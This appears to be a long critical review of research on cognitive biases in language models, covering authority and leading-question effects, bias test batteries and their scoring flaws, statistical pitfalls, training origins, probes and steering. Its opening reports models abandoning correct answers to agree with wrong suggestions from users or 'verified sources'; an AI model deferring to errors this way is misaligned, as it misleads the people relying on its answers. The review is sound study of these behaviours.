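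A model might follow a suggestion because the source seems reliable, or because its training rewarded agreeing with users. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) separated these explanations by giving models the same wrong answers to trivia questions, attributed either to a "verified source" or to a user who claimed to be an expert. In seven of eight models, suggestions attributed to the verified source overturned 45% to 88% of correct answers. Most models followed the verified source more often than they followed the user. A factual note in a similar format overturned at most 2.9% of correct answers in the open-weight models.

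Kumar and Chopra also looked for the cause inside the models by measuring how each kind of suggestion changed a model's internal activity on average, then removing that component while the model answered. In Qwen3.5, removing the component for sources reduced agreement with a wrong source by 69.6 points and with a wrong user by 16.8. Removing the component for users reduced agreement with a wrong source by 10.8 points and with a wrong user by 41.6. Two other models gave similar results. Agreement with users and agreement with sources therefore seem to be at least partly separate in these models, so training a model not to flatter its user may not stop it from accepting errors in a document.

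The medical tests mostly don't make this distinction. Schmidgall and colleagues' sentences attribute opinions to patients, colleagues and the model itself. Rewriting each suggestion as the user's own opinion would show how much of the effect comes from agreeing with the user. *BASIL* (2025) makes this kind of comparison. It replaces an unnamed person's prediction with the user's own and scores the model's response to each against Bayes' rule.

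### Suggestions inside the question

A question can suggest an answer without attributing it to anyone. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tests this in law, medicine, finance and robotics. In one case, someone wants to sue a national chain after its local shop has closed. The correct category is "courts", but a leading question might ask, "Is this a consumer question?" Another version first mentions the person's dissatisfaction with the shop.

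Kim and colleagues call this framing, but their questions name different answers or draw attention to different facts, rather than describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss. A user who asks whether something is a consumer question may well have a reason to think so, and a model can reasonably treat the question as weak evidence that it is one.

Nine open-weight models answered multiple-choice versions of the legal, financial and medical cases. With neutral questions, they got 55% to 62% right. Naming the right answer or a wrong one in the question strongly affected small models. Llama 3.1 8B got 84.4% right when the question named the right answer and 34.3% when it named a wrong one. The larger Llama 3.1 70B was less affected by either kind of hint, getting 67.3% and 61.0% right.

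Drawing attention to misleading facts without asking a leading question did not lower accuracy. It was 67% to 85% in that condition, higher than with neutral questions. In the example Kim and colleagues print, the question still names the correct category, which may explain the higher accuracy. Leading questions seem to lower accuracy mainly by naming a wrong answer, and much less through the assumptions around it.

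### A biased message earlier in the conversation

A user's biased reasoning might also affect how a model handles a later question. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) compared eight models' scores on tests of nine biases after a biased message, a neutral message and no message. These tests measure how much a model's responses differ between control and treatment prompts, not whether they are correct.

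Compared with no message, a biased message raised scores in six of the eight models, and a neutral message raised them in seven. In most of those seven, the biased message raised scores less than the neutral one did. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, averaged 0.350 with no message, 0.436 after a neutral one and 0.401 after a biased one. Without the neutral condition, the researchers would have attributed the increase to the user's bias, even though any message could produce it. A message showing a particular bias, such as anchoring, was also no more likely to affect the score for that bias than a message showing a different one.

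Even the increase after a neutral message may mean that earlier messages made the models' answers less consistent, rather than more biased. Weerasekara and colleagues ignored the sign of each score, so a shift opposite to the human bias counted as much as a shift towards it. A model that scored +0.4 on half of the items and −0.4 on the other half would average 0.4 by their method, despite having no overall lean. Averaging the signed scores would help to distinguish inconsistency from bias.

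## Large test batteries: how wording and scoring change the result

Weerasekara and colleagues took their test items from one of the largest collections of bias tests for language models. These collections, called batteries, are the main evidence for the claim that all models have human biases. They cover many more situations than a single experiment, but their results depend heavily on how researchers word the prompts and score the answers.

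### Thirty biases in twenty models

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) covers 30 biases that often appear in management publications, selected from a chart of 188. The researchers wrote a control template and a treatment template for each bias. GPT-4o then filled the gaps in each pair to suit 200 management scenarios, five times per scenario, which produced 1,000 tests per bias and 30,000 in total. The researchers checked 300 of the tests by hand and found flaws in three.

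In one anchoring test, the model plays a marketing manager at a telecommunications company who must decide what share of a budget to allocate to promoting a new service on social media. The control prompt gives 11 options, from 0% to 100%. The treatment prompt begins with an extra question, whether the model intends to allocate more than 87%.

Malberg and colleagues ran the battery on 20 models, ranging from 1 billion to over 175 billion parameters. On a scale from −1 to 1, where a positive score means a bias in the same direction as in humans, the models averaged 0.41 for framing and 0.39 for anchoring. Only two of the 30 biases had strongly negative averages. The researchers concluded that most human biases are also present in most language models.

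Some of the tests count reasonable behaviour as a bias, though. In the test of risk compensation, the model reads that a new regulation has made a risky choice safer, and any greater willingness to take the risk counts as a bias. But it makes sense to take a risk more readily once it is smaller, and Malberg and colleagues mention that some researchers explain the effect as rational.

The test of loss aversion has an arithmetical problem. The model chooses between a sure gain and a gamble with equal chances of winning λ times that amount or losing the amount itself. Malberg and colleagues set λ above 2 and write that the gamble is more profitable on average. For a sure gain of a, the gamble's average value is:

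½ × λa − ½ × a = a(λ − 1) ÷ 2

A gamble with equal chances of winning λa or losing a is worth more on average than a sure gain of a only if λ is above 3. If the sure gain is $100 and λ is 2.5, the gamble wins $250 or loses $100, so it is worth $75 on average. A model that took the sure $100 would be choosing the better option, but the test would count it as loss averse.

### How the score works

Malberg and colleagues scored each pair of answers with one formula:

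score = k × (|a₁ − y₁| − |a₂ − y₂|) ÷ max(|a₁ − y₁|, |a₂ − y₂|)

Here a₁ is the control answer, a₂ is the treatment answer, and y₁ and y₂ are reference values that depend on the test. The parameter k is 1 or −1 and sets which direction counts as human. Most of the tests don't need reference values, which leaves a simpler formula:

score = k × (a₁ − a₂) ÷ max(a₁, a₂)

Because of the division, the same shift gets a different score at different points on the scale. The table gives invented answers on a scale from 1 to 7, with k = 1. A reference value of 0 means the simpler formula applies.

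| Control answer | Treatment answer | Reference value | Share of the scale moved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.00 |

When one answer equals the reference value, any difference between the two answers gets the maximum score, even if it is only one step. A four-step shift can score zero if the two answers are equally far from the reference value on opposite sides. We therefore can't tell from an average of 0.4 how far the models' answers moved.

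The researchers also scored a program that picked its answers at random. Its average score was close to zero for every bias, as expected. But they compared the models' overall bias by averaging the size of the scores, ignoring the sign. This measure partly reflects inconsistency, because the random program scored higher on it than any model did. The program averaged 0.54, while the 20 models averaged 0.36 and none exceeded 0.41.

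The eight models Weerasekara and colleagues tested averaged between 0.34 and 0.44 on this measure with no earlier message, again below the score for random answers. Adding a neutral message lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku's average by 0.10, which might mean the model became less biased or just more consistent.

Low scores can also be misleading. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model tested, had some of the lowest signed scores, but it failed to choose an option in 33% of the tests. Malberg and colleagues suspect that its answers involved little real reasoning.

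### A tendency to agree

A model that gives high ratings to whatever it is asked can also appear to have a bias. Information bias, the habit of seeking information that can't affect a decision, had the highest average in the battery, at 0.54. The control prompt asks how confident the model is in a plan, and the treatment prompt asks whether it needs more information. High answers to both count as bias, but a model that tends to say yes would also give them. A sensible manager who likes a plan but would still read a free report about it might answer the same way.

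Personality questionnaires deal with this problem by wording some statements in reverse. An anxious person should agree with "I worry a lot" and disagree with "I rarely worry", whereas someone who agrees with everything will agree with both. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) uses this difference to separate real traits from habits of answering. Across a group of respondents, the average ratings for the two kinds of statement are related as follows:

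covariance = variance in the habit of agreeing − variance in the trait

In people, the covariance for a scale of anxiety and similar traits was negative, so most of the differences between people came from the trait. In language models it was positive, so the apparent differences in personality between models mostly reflected how readily each one agreed with statements.

Malberg and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options in half of their tests. This helps control for a preference for the first or last option, but not for a preference for saying yes. Also asking the model whether it already has enough information would help show whether a preference for saying yes explains the high score for information bias.

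### Almost three million answers

*The Bias is in the Details* collected more answers from fewer scenarios. The researchers worked with psychologists to write 220 templates, with 20 to 40 for each of eight biases. They made 25 versions of each template by changing details such as names and numbers, and wrote each version at five levels of detail. They ran these prompts on 45 models, some at several randomness settings, and collected 2,887,500 answers, or 13,125 per template.

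The models gave answers consistent with a bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. Models differed widely. On the framing prompts, for example, Phi-3.5-mini gave the biased answer 73.8% of the time and Phi-4 17.8%. Adding detail to the prompts reduced most of the biases but increased overattribution, the tendency to explain behaviour by someone's character instead of their circumstances, by up to 8.8%.

These percentages are hard to interpret because the scoring doesn't compare a treatment prompt with a control. If a question has two options, a model that chooses at random will give the biased answer half the time, so 30% could mean the model leans away from the bias. Irrelevant answers also make a model look resistant, because the researchers scored every answer as unbiased unless it showed the bias.

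The models answered in their own words, and a program identified which option they had chosen by finding text that resembled each option and checking whether the surrounding words were positive or negative. The program could misidentify the choice if a model wrote, for example, that driving feels safe and comfortable but flying causes fewer deaths.

A test doesn't need a control prompt if one option is plainly wrong. In a framing example from the paper, one surgeon has an 11% mortality rate and another has an 83% success rate. The first surgeon's patients survive 89% of the time, so choosing the second because of the positive wording is a mistake.

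The example of representativeness is much less convincing. You meet an electrician and a therapist, one in overalls and boots and the other in dress trousers and a shirt, and have to guess which is the therapist. The researchers consider it biased to choose the person in the shirt because they think both people are equally likely to be the therapist. But electricians wear overalls to work much more often than therapists do, so the clothes are good evidence.

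### Why more answers don't make up for few wordings

Suppose a researcher tests a bias with five differently worded pairs of prompts and gets average effects of 0.28, 0.21, 0.08, 0.03 and −0.10. The overall average is 0.10, and the standard deviation between wordings is 0.15. To find out whether the bias would appear with other wordings, we need the standard error, which measures how much the average would typically vary if the researcher chose five new ones:

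standard error = 0.15 ÷ √5 = 0.067

The effect is 1.5 times its standard error. With five wordings, it would have to be about 2.8 times its standard error to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.29, so the real average could be zero.

If a researcher tests each wording 1,000 times and treats the results as 5,000 independent measurements with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error becomes 0.5 ÷ √5,000 = 0.007, and the effect is 14 times the standard error. This shows only that the average for these five wordings is above zero, though it could be mistaken for overwhelming evidence of a bias.

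With W wordings and n measurements of each, the correct formula includes both sources of variation:

standard error = √(0.15² ÷ W + 0.5² ÷ (W × n))

| Wordings | Measurements of each | Total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 0.071 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.067 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 0.067 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 0.022 |
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 0.010 |

Increasing the number of measurements from 500 to 50,000 with the same five wordings hardly reduces the standard error, but spreading 5,000 measurements over 50 wordings cuts it by two thirds.

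*AI biases work* (2024) describes 40,000 conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 across only six experiments. In the framing experiment, GPT-3.5 chose the risky option 84.93% of the time and GPT-4 chose it 3.43% of the time. With so many conversations, those percentages are very precise for the prompts used, but a different scenario might have produced very different ones. GPT-4's answers varied much less than GPT-3.5's. If a researcher treats a model's repeated answers as independent, the standard error looks smaller the more alike the answers are, even though the repeats add almost no information.

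By this reasoning, the 220 templates in *The Bias is in the Details* matter much more than its millions of answers. Malberg and colleagues' battery has 200 scenarios for each bias, which is good evidence that an effect doesn't depend on the industry or the job. But every anchoring test uses the same template, with the same question about allocating more than a certain percentage, so the battery can't show whether the effect would persist if the anchor were presented differently.

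### Signed scores for six biases

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, took 30 tests from this battery, five for each of six biases. The study made 12,350 calls to seven models released in 2025 or later, including versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek and Qwen3. Each model answered each prompt ten times at each setting. Kraishan measured the average shift as a share of the scale:

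signed score = k × (average treatment answer − average control answer) ÷ (number of options − 1)

On this measure, a one-step shift counts the same everywhere on the scale. Kraishan also treated the test item as the unit of evidence, so each result in the table is based on five items, no matter how many answers the models gave.

| Bias | Signed score | 95% confidence interval | p-value, corrected for six tests |
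|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 0.163 | 0.111 to 0.215 | 0.037 |
| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to 0.005 | 0.256 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 | 0.197 |
| Confirmation | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 | 0.227 |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 | 0.010 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to 0.031 | 0.256 |

Only anchoring biased the models in the same direction as people. The anchors moved the models' answers by an average of about 16 percentage points on a scale from 0% to 100%. The framing effect was reliably negative, meaning opposite to the human one. Escalation of commitment (persisting with one's own failing decisions), confirmation bias and loss aversion were also negative in all seven models, but five items were too few to show that this holds for these biases in general.

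Loss aversion had by far the largest average, but results varied so much across its five items that the confidence interval includes zero. Treating every answer as independent would have made this look like the strongest finding in the study.

Contrary to what Kraishan argues, the choice of items alone could have made all seven models lean the same way, because they all answered the same five. If those five happened to favour negative scores, they could have affected every model similarly. Agreement between the models is therefore little evidence about what would happen with other items.

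### Are the negative scores real?

The models Malberg and colleagues tested averaged 0.41 for framing and 0.33 for loss aversion, so Kraishan's negative scores are surprising. Kraishan says the difference may come from the newer models, the small selection of items, or the use of repeated answers instead of single ones.

Another possible reason is that Malberg and colleagues' simpler formula subtracts the treatment answer from the control answer, whereas Kraishan's does the reverse. Suppose k is 1, and a model answers 6 to the control prompt and 4 to the treatment prompt on a 7-point scale. The first formula gives (6 − 4) ÷ 6 = 0.33, and the second gives (4 − 6) ÷ 6 = −0.33.

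Kraishan reports applying the battery's values of k "as specified". If that means using them unchanged, every test based on the simpler formula would get the wrong sign, so a human-like framing effect would appear reversed. The anchoring score could be affected differently, because Kraishan's formula has no reference value to show whether the anchor was above or below the control answer.

The software may correct for all of this, and newer models may really differ from older ones. Kraishan has released the data, so another researcher could settle this by applying Malberg and colleagues' formula to the same answers. Until then, the negative scores are weak evidence that models tend in the opposite direction to human biases.

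A separate problem is that Kraishan interprets any nonzero score as sensitivity to something irrelevant, which does not fit the loss aversion test. In that test, the control and treatment prompts offer the same sure gain and the same gamble in swapped positions, and the test measures whether the model consistently prefers one of them. A model that always preferred the gamble would get a large score without being inconsistent, and if λ was above 3 it would also be choosing the more profitable option. Kraishan similarly suggests that the models may have been maximising expected value.

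### Does longer reasoning help?

Kraishan mainly asked whether models become less biased when they reason longer before answering. The experiment limited the reasoning to 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens and recorded how many tokens the models actually used.

| Limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
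| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

The limits affected the models very differently. Claude used more tokens when the limit was higher but never came close to the larger limits. GPT-5.1 used about the same number at every limit above zero. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoned even when the limit was zero, and often exceeded the limit of 1,024. Reporting only the limits would have made the reasoning tested seem much longer than it was.

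More reasoning did not reliably reduce the size of the scores over the range the models used. Reasoning models scored 0.031 higher on average than comparable models without reasoning, but the confidence interval, from −0.010 to 0.074, includes zero. These results don't depend on the signs, so they would hold even if k were wrong.

They do depend on larger scores being worse. If reasoning led a model to firmly prefer a profitable gamble, its loss aversion score would grow even though its decision had improved. Testing each bias separately avoids this, and Kraishan found no reliable effect of reasoning on any of the six. But with five items per bias, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement.

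Kraishan also tried telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering the anchoring questions. This reduced the score on all five items, but only by 0.015 on average, or about 1.5 of the 16 percentage points. The result was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Kraishan did not compare this instruction with an unrelated one of similar length, so restating the numbers may not have been what helped.

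### Rewording, repetition and inconsistency

A model's answer can change because the wording changed or because the model chooses its words partly at random. *BiAxisBias* (2026) compares these two effects across 320 combinations of a model and a statement it was asked to agree or disagree with. When a model received the same prompt three times, its answer changed at least once in 6.25% of combinations. When it received three wordings with the same meaning, its answer changed in 10.5% on average.

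Rewording therefore added about four percentage points to the ordinary variation. It had less effect on comparisons between models, since four of the five wordings tested produced nearly the same ranking as the combined results. But the claim that models are biased is about the level of bias, which can be uncertain even when the ranking is stable.

Changes like these are prompt sensitivity if they go in no particular direction, but some rewordings consistently shift results one way. *How Reliable Are LLMs* (2026) tested eight models on probability problems and found that performance fell by more than 20% when disguised versions replaced the well-known wordings. Random sensitivity would have improved some answers and worsened others, leaving the average about the same. The large overall fall suggests that the models had partly learned the familiar versions.

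Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi gave seven models 12 classic tasks, ten times each, and recorded whether each wrong answer matched the usual human error. The table covers four of the models and leaves out refusals and correct answers with faulty reasoning.

| Model | Correct, with sound reasoning | Human-like error | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 4.2% | 15.0% |
| Claude 2 | 55.0% | 12.5% | 21.6% |
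| GPT-3.5 | 29.2% | 21.7% | 44.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.0% | 3.3% | 70.0% |

Claude 2 had the highest proportion of human-like errors among its wrong answers, and even that was only 37%. Counting every wrong answer as a bias would have greatly exaggerated how human these models were. For example, no known human bias explains the error Google's Bard made in a version of Wason's task, when it correctly worked out that it should turn over two cards but named only one of them in its final answer.

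Repeating a prompt is still the right way to measure how much a model's answers vary between attempts. A user who asks only once may get a wrong answer, even if the average over ten attempts looks good.

### Preferences and beliefs

Averaging over many biases can also hide differences between kinds of task. Bini and colleagues tested 12 models from 2023 and 2024 on six questions about preferences and ten about beliefs. They judged preferences against expected utility theory, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability, and beliefs against Bayes' rule.

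One of the preference questions has two parts. In the first, you receive $1,000 and then choose between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the second, you receive $2,000 and then choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both parts offer the same choice between ending up with $1,500 for certain and a 50% chance each of ending up with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure option in the first part and the gamble in the second.

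Larger and newer models gave more human-like answers to the preference questions. Claude 2 gave human-like answers to one of the six, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four. Larger and newer models were also more accurate on the belief questions. Gemini 1.0 Pro got two of the ten right, Gemini 1.5 Flash got five and Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten.

Three and four human-like answers differ by only one question, so the evidence about preferences is weak. The improvement on beliefs is much larger, but many of the questions come from famous papers, and the bigger models may have learned the answers.

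A forecasting task provides better evidence, because a model can't look up the answer. The models saw a series of numbers in which each value depended partly on the one before:

next value = μ + ρ × current value + random change

If μ is 0, ρ is 0.5 and the current value is 10, the best forecast is 5. Someone who thinks ρ is 0.8 will forecast 8, overestimating how long the high value will last. Three smaller models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash) made this mistake, as people do. The larger models' forecasts were close to correct.

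In another task, the models looked at charts of share prices and decided how much to invest. The larger models' investments depended more on which parts of the chart stood out, which also influences people. This comparison covers at most six models, because only half of the 12 could read charts. But both tasks fit the pattern in the questions. A single bias score for each model would have hidden that pattern, because the improvement in beliefs could cancel out the change in preferences.

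The standard is also easier to defend for beliefs than for preferences. A forecast of 8 is wrong if the best forecast is 5, but a person who accepts a lower average return to avoid a risk may not be making a mistake. Bini and colleagues told the models to act as rational investors who follow expected utility theory, which made both kinds of answer somewhat more rational. Choices that still violate the theory after that instruction are easier to call errors, because the user has specified the standard.

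## Where biases come from and how far they can be reduced

Comparing a model's answers can show that it is biased, but usually not why. Researchers who can retrain the model, or alter its internal activity while it answers, can test possible causes by checking whether the bias changes.

### Biases that appear after instruction tuning

Developers train a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to continue huge amounts of text. In instruction tuning, it learns from example requests paired with good responses, and many models then train on human feedback. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared models before and after these later stages, testing for belief bias and two biases in choice, the certainty effect and the decoy effect.

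The certainty effect is an excessive preference for sure things. One of their tests has these two choices:

- **Control:** a 20% chance of $4,000, or a 25% chance of $3,000
- **Treatment:** an 80% chance of $4,000, or $3,000 for certain

The treatment multiplies both chances by four. If u is the value someone places on a sum of money, and nothing is worth 0, the $4,000 option is better in the control when:

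0.20 × u($4,000) > 0.25 × u($3,000)

Multiplying both sides by four gives the condition for the treatment, 0.80 × u($4,000) > u($3,000). A person can choose the $3,000 option both times out of caution, or the $4,000 option both times if they are bold. Many people switch between the two, although under expected utility theory nobody with a clear preference should.

The score is the share of treatment answers that choose a target option minus the share of control answers that do. For belief bias, the target is the correct answer, so the score is the model's accuracy when the conclusion's believability suggests the correct answer minus its accuracy when the argument uses made-up words.

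| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| DaVinci-003 (tuned) | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 (tuned) | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct (tuned) | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

All the scores are higher after tuning, although the rise in T5's certainty effect was not statistically significant. Results were less consistent for the decoy effect, a shift towards one of two products when a third is added that is plainly worse than that product but not plainly worse than the other. When the decoy was meant to favour the more expensive product, tuning raised the score from 0.03 to 0.24 in Mistral but lowered it from 0.02 to −0.18 in T5. Flan-T5, the tuned version of T5, already chose the expensive product almost every time without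 a decoy, so a decoy could hardly make it choose that product more often.

Tuning may only reveal the biases it appears to create. In the decoy tests, the original DaVinci nearly always chose whichever option came last. A model that ignores the content of the options can't respond to a change in them, so a bias score near zero may mean that it wasn't doing the task. On the syllogisms, accuracy and bias rose together across the GPT-3 models. GPT-4 was an exception, getting 84% right with less belief bias than the two tuned GPT-3 models.

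The scoring also raises doubts, because Itzhak and colleagues judged the untuned models by the probabilities they gave to fixed answers and the tuned models by what they wrote. And some of the belief bias may come from difficulty with made-up words. Flan-T5 accepted valid arguments 50 percentage points more often when they had believable conclusions than when they were about things called "zint" and "snaff". Comparing believable with unbelievable conclusions, both in ordinary words, would avoid this problem.

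### Swapping the training data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of pretraining and finetuning with an experiment they call cross-tuning. They tuned each of two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They repeated each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which determine chance details of training such as the order of the examples.

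They scored the resulting 12 models on 32 biases, 30 of them from Malberg and colleagues' battery. Changing the instruction data should change a bias that comes from that data, but not one that comes from pretraining. The table shows scores for four of the biases, averaged over the three seeds.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
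| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Endowment effect | −0.55 | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.18 |

Framing and belief bias varied with the pretrained model. Loss aversion varied instead with the fine-tuning data. All six models tuned on Tulu-2 scored above zero, and none of the six tuned on Flan scored above 0.01. With 32 biases, one or two such patterns could arise by chance. The endowment effect, the tendency to overvalue what one already owns, didn't consistently vary with either the pretrained model or the fine-tuning data.

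To compare the overall influence of pretraining and instruction tuning, the researchers treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measured the distances between points. On average, models with the same pretraining were about 11% closer together than models with different pretraining, compared with about 4% for models with the same instruction data. The researchers concluded that pretraining is the main source of the biases, and they found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral tuned by others.

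Pretraining seems to matter more than instruction data, but both effects are small compared with the remaining variation. Three copies of OLMo tuned on the same Tulu-2 data scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status quo bias. The third score indicates a human-like bias and the first two indicate its opposite, so a study of only one copy could have reported either. Companies usually release one version of a model, and testing it can't show whether another run of the same training would have produced the same bias.

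To save money, the researchers used a lighter method than full tuning and only 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples. Their copies of Flan-T5 averaged 0.11 for framing, while the original scored 0.44. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as pretraining text, so the experiment doesn't show that human writing caused the biases. Testing that would require pretraining the same kind of model on different collections of text, which the researchers considered too expensive.

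Swapping the instruction-tuning data shows that replacing Tulu-2 with Flan would have done little to reduce OLMo's framing score. A behavioural test alone would have found a stronger framing effect in OLMo than in T5, but it wouldn't have shown which stage of training was responsible. The experiment doesn't show that the score measures an error, because the score has all the problems of the test battery it came from.

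### What a probe detects

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these numbers. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. If a probe correctly identifies which sentences are about the past, for example, the activations contain that information.

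In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (April 2026) used probes to look for biases inside Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. They took their test items from four existing datasets, including Malberg and colleagues' battery and a dataset about social stereotypes, which are closer to unfairness than to cognitive bias.

The first probes had to distinguish a "biased" version of each prompt from a "neutral" one. In the published example, both versions mention another company's failed product and then ask how likely a new project is to fail. The only difference is that the neutral version starts with an instruction to think carefully and rely on objective facts. The probes were right over 99% of the time, and 100% of the time in the best layers.

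Huang and colleagues realised that the probes had learned to detect the instruction. One clue was their nearly perfect accuracy in the earliest layers, before the model had done much processing. Another was that they scored 100% on all 30 biases in the battery, even though these have little in common.

Huang and colleagues then wrote a contrastive version, in which both prompts contain guidance of the same length about the same mental shortcut, or heuristic. For judgment biases, one prompt describes earlier examples as reliable indicators and adds that such heuristics "typically provide efficient and reasonable answers". The other describes them as unreliable and adds that heuristics can lead to systematic errors. The new probes averaged 97.8% accuracy, which Huang and colleagues take as evidence that the probes had found the biases themselves.

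But these probes only distinguish between two instructions, because the label for each prompt records which instruction it contains, not whether the model's answer was biased. A probe could score 100% on a model that encodes which instruction it received but answers every question correctly regardless.

The first clue hasn't gone away either. For judgment biases, the probes averaged 99.82% over 80 layers. No layer can exceed 100%, so the lowest possible accuracy for any single layer is:

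80 × 99.82 − 79 × 100 = 85.6%

The probes were therefore at least 85.6% accurate even in the first layer. A more convincing probe would have to predict, from prompts without any guidance, whether an anchor or a change of wording would alter the model's answer.

### Steering a model away from a bias

Researchers can also change the activations and see what happens to the answers, a method called steering. Huang and colleagues averaged the activations for each kind of guidance and subtracted one average from the other. The result, v, is the direction in which the activations move when the prompt encourages the shortcut. While the model answered, they moved its activations the other way:

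new activations = old activations − α × v

The number α sets the strength. At the best settings, steering reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%.

Random directions reduced bias about as much as v did, so this result is not strong causal evidence. When Huang and colleagues steered the models in 100 random directions at a strength of 1.5, the bias score fell by 0.087 to 0.145, compared with 0.116 to 0.130 for the learned directions. None of the eight comparisons was statistically significant, and the random directions did better in three of them. These figures contradict the researchers' claim that the learned directions are consistently better.

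Random interference can lower a bias score because the score doesn't measure whether the answers are good. For judgment biases, an answer counts as biased if it differs between the control and treatment prompts, so a damaged model that answered "50%" to everything would appear completely unbiased. In preliminary tests, Huang and colleagues eliminated the measured bias with strengths of 3 to 8, but question-answering accuracy had already fallen from 100% to zero at a strength of 1.

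They then chose settings at which the models kept at least half their accuracy on questions, and measured the side effects on 25 other benchmarks. The table compares these settings with the ones that produced the main result.

| Model and type of bias | Strength for main result | Strength in benchmark tests | Bias reduction in those tests | Change in benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, judgment | 2.6 | 0.1 | 6.2% | +0.1 points |
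| Llama, information processing | 3.0 | 0.1 | 4.7% | +0.3 points |
| Llama, social | 1.7 | 0.1 | 8.7% | −0.9 points |
| Llama, response | 1.6 | 0.1 | 7.1% | 0.0 points |
| Qwen, judgment | 3.0 | 2.2 | 13.5% | −19.0 points |
| Qwen, information processing | 3.0 | 1.8 | 12.8% | −10.8 points |
| Qwen, social | 0.4 | 0.1 | 14.3% | −0.3 points |
| Qwen, response | 0.3 | 0.1 | 15.1% | −1.1 points |

Llama kept its abilities only when steering was at least 16 times weaker than in the main result, and its bias then fell by 5% to 9%. Llama was therefore not shown to work properly at the strength that reduced its bias by 26% to 32%. Steering Qwen against judgment biases lowered its score on a test of medical knowledge by 50.5 percentage points, so such steering would be a poor way for a hospital to get less biased advice.

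### Changing the prompt

Most users can't retrain or steer a model, but they can change the prompt. Huang and colleagues tested whether telling GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Qwen to think carefully and rely on objective facts reduces their bias. The table shows some of the largest changes for judgment biases, averaged over the three models.

| Bias | Accuracy without instruction | Accuracy with instruction | Change in points |
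|---|---|---|---|
| Illusion of control | 16.5% | 24.2% | +7.7 |
| Framing | 17.7% | 24.3% | +6.6 |
| Mental accounting | 33.4% | 16.8% | −16.6 |
| Disposition effect | 82.4% | 62.8% | −19.6 |
| Hyperbolic discounting | 42.8% | 21.8% | −21.0 |

Hyperbolic discounting is an excessive preference for smaller, sooner rewards. The disposition effect is a tendency to sell investments that have gained value and keep those that have lost value. Huang and colleagues suggest that the instruction interfered with useful heuristics for financial decisions.

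There may be a simpler reason, because "accuracy" here means giving the same answer as in the control version. Suppose a model answers 60% to both the control and the treatment prompts, and careful thought would lead it to answer 70% to both. If only the treatment prompt includes the instruction, the model still answers 60% to the control but now answers 70% to the treatment, so its accuracy falls even though one answer has improved. Adding the instruction to both prompts would show whether this explains the results.

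*Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models: A Survey and Mitigation Experiments* (Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2024) tested two other instructions on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models had to choose the better of two answers to a question. Asking a model to watch out for a named bias generally helped. When GPT-3.5 was asked to answer as most people would, its preference for answers labelled as its own fell from 0.076 to 0.014, but its bandwagon score rose from 0.524 to 0.955.

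The bandwagon score measures how often the model follows a stated majority, for example after reading that 80% of people prefer one of the answers. If a user then asks what most people would say, the majority's choice is the correct reply, so GPT-3.5's higher score shows that it did what the prompt asked.

A model can also rewrite the prompt to remove whatever might bias it, and then answer the new version. Echterhoff and colleagues proposed this method, called self-help, in BiasBuster, a collection of 13,465 prompts for measuring and reducing bias. They report that it works without anyone having to write examples for each bias.

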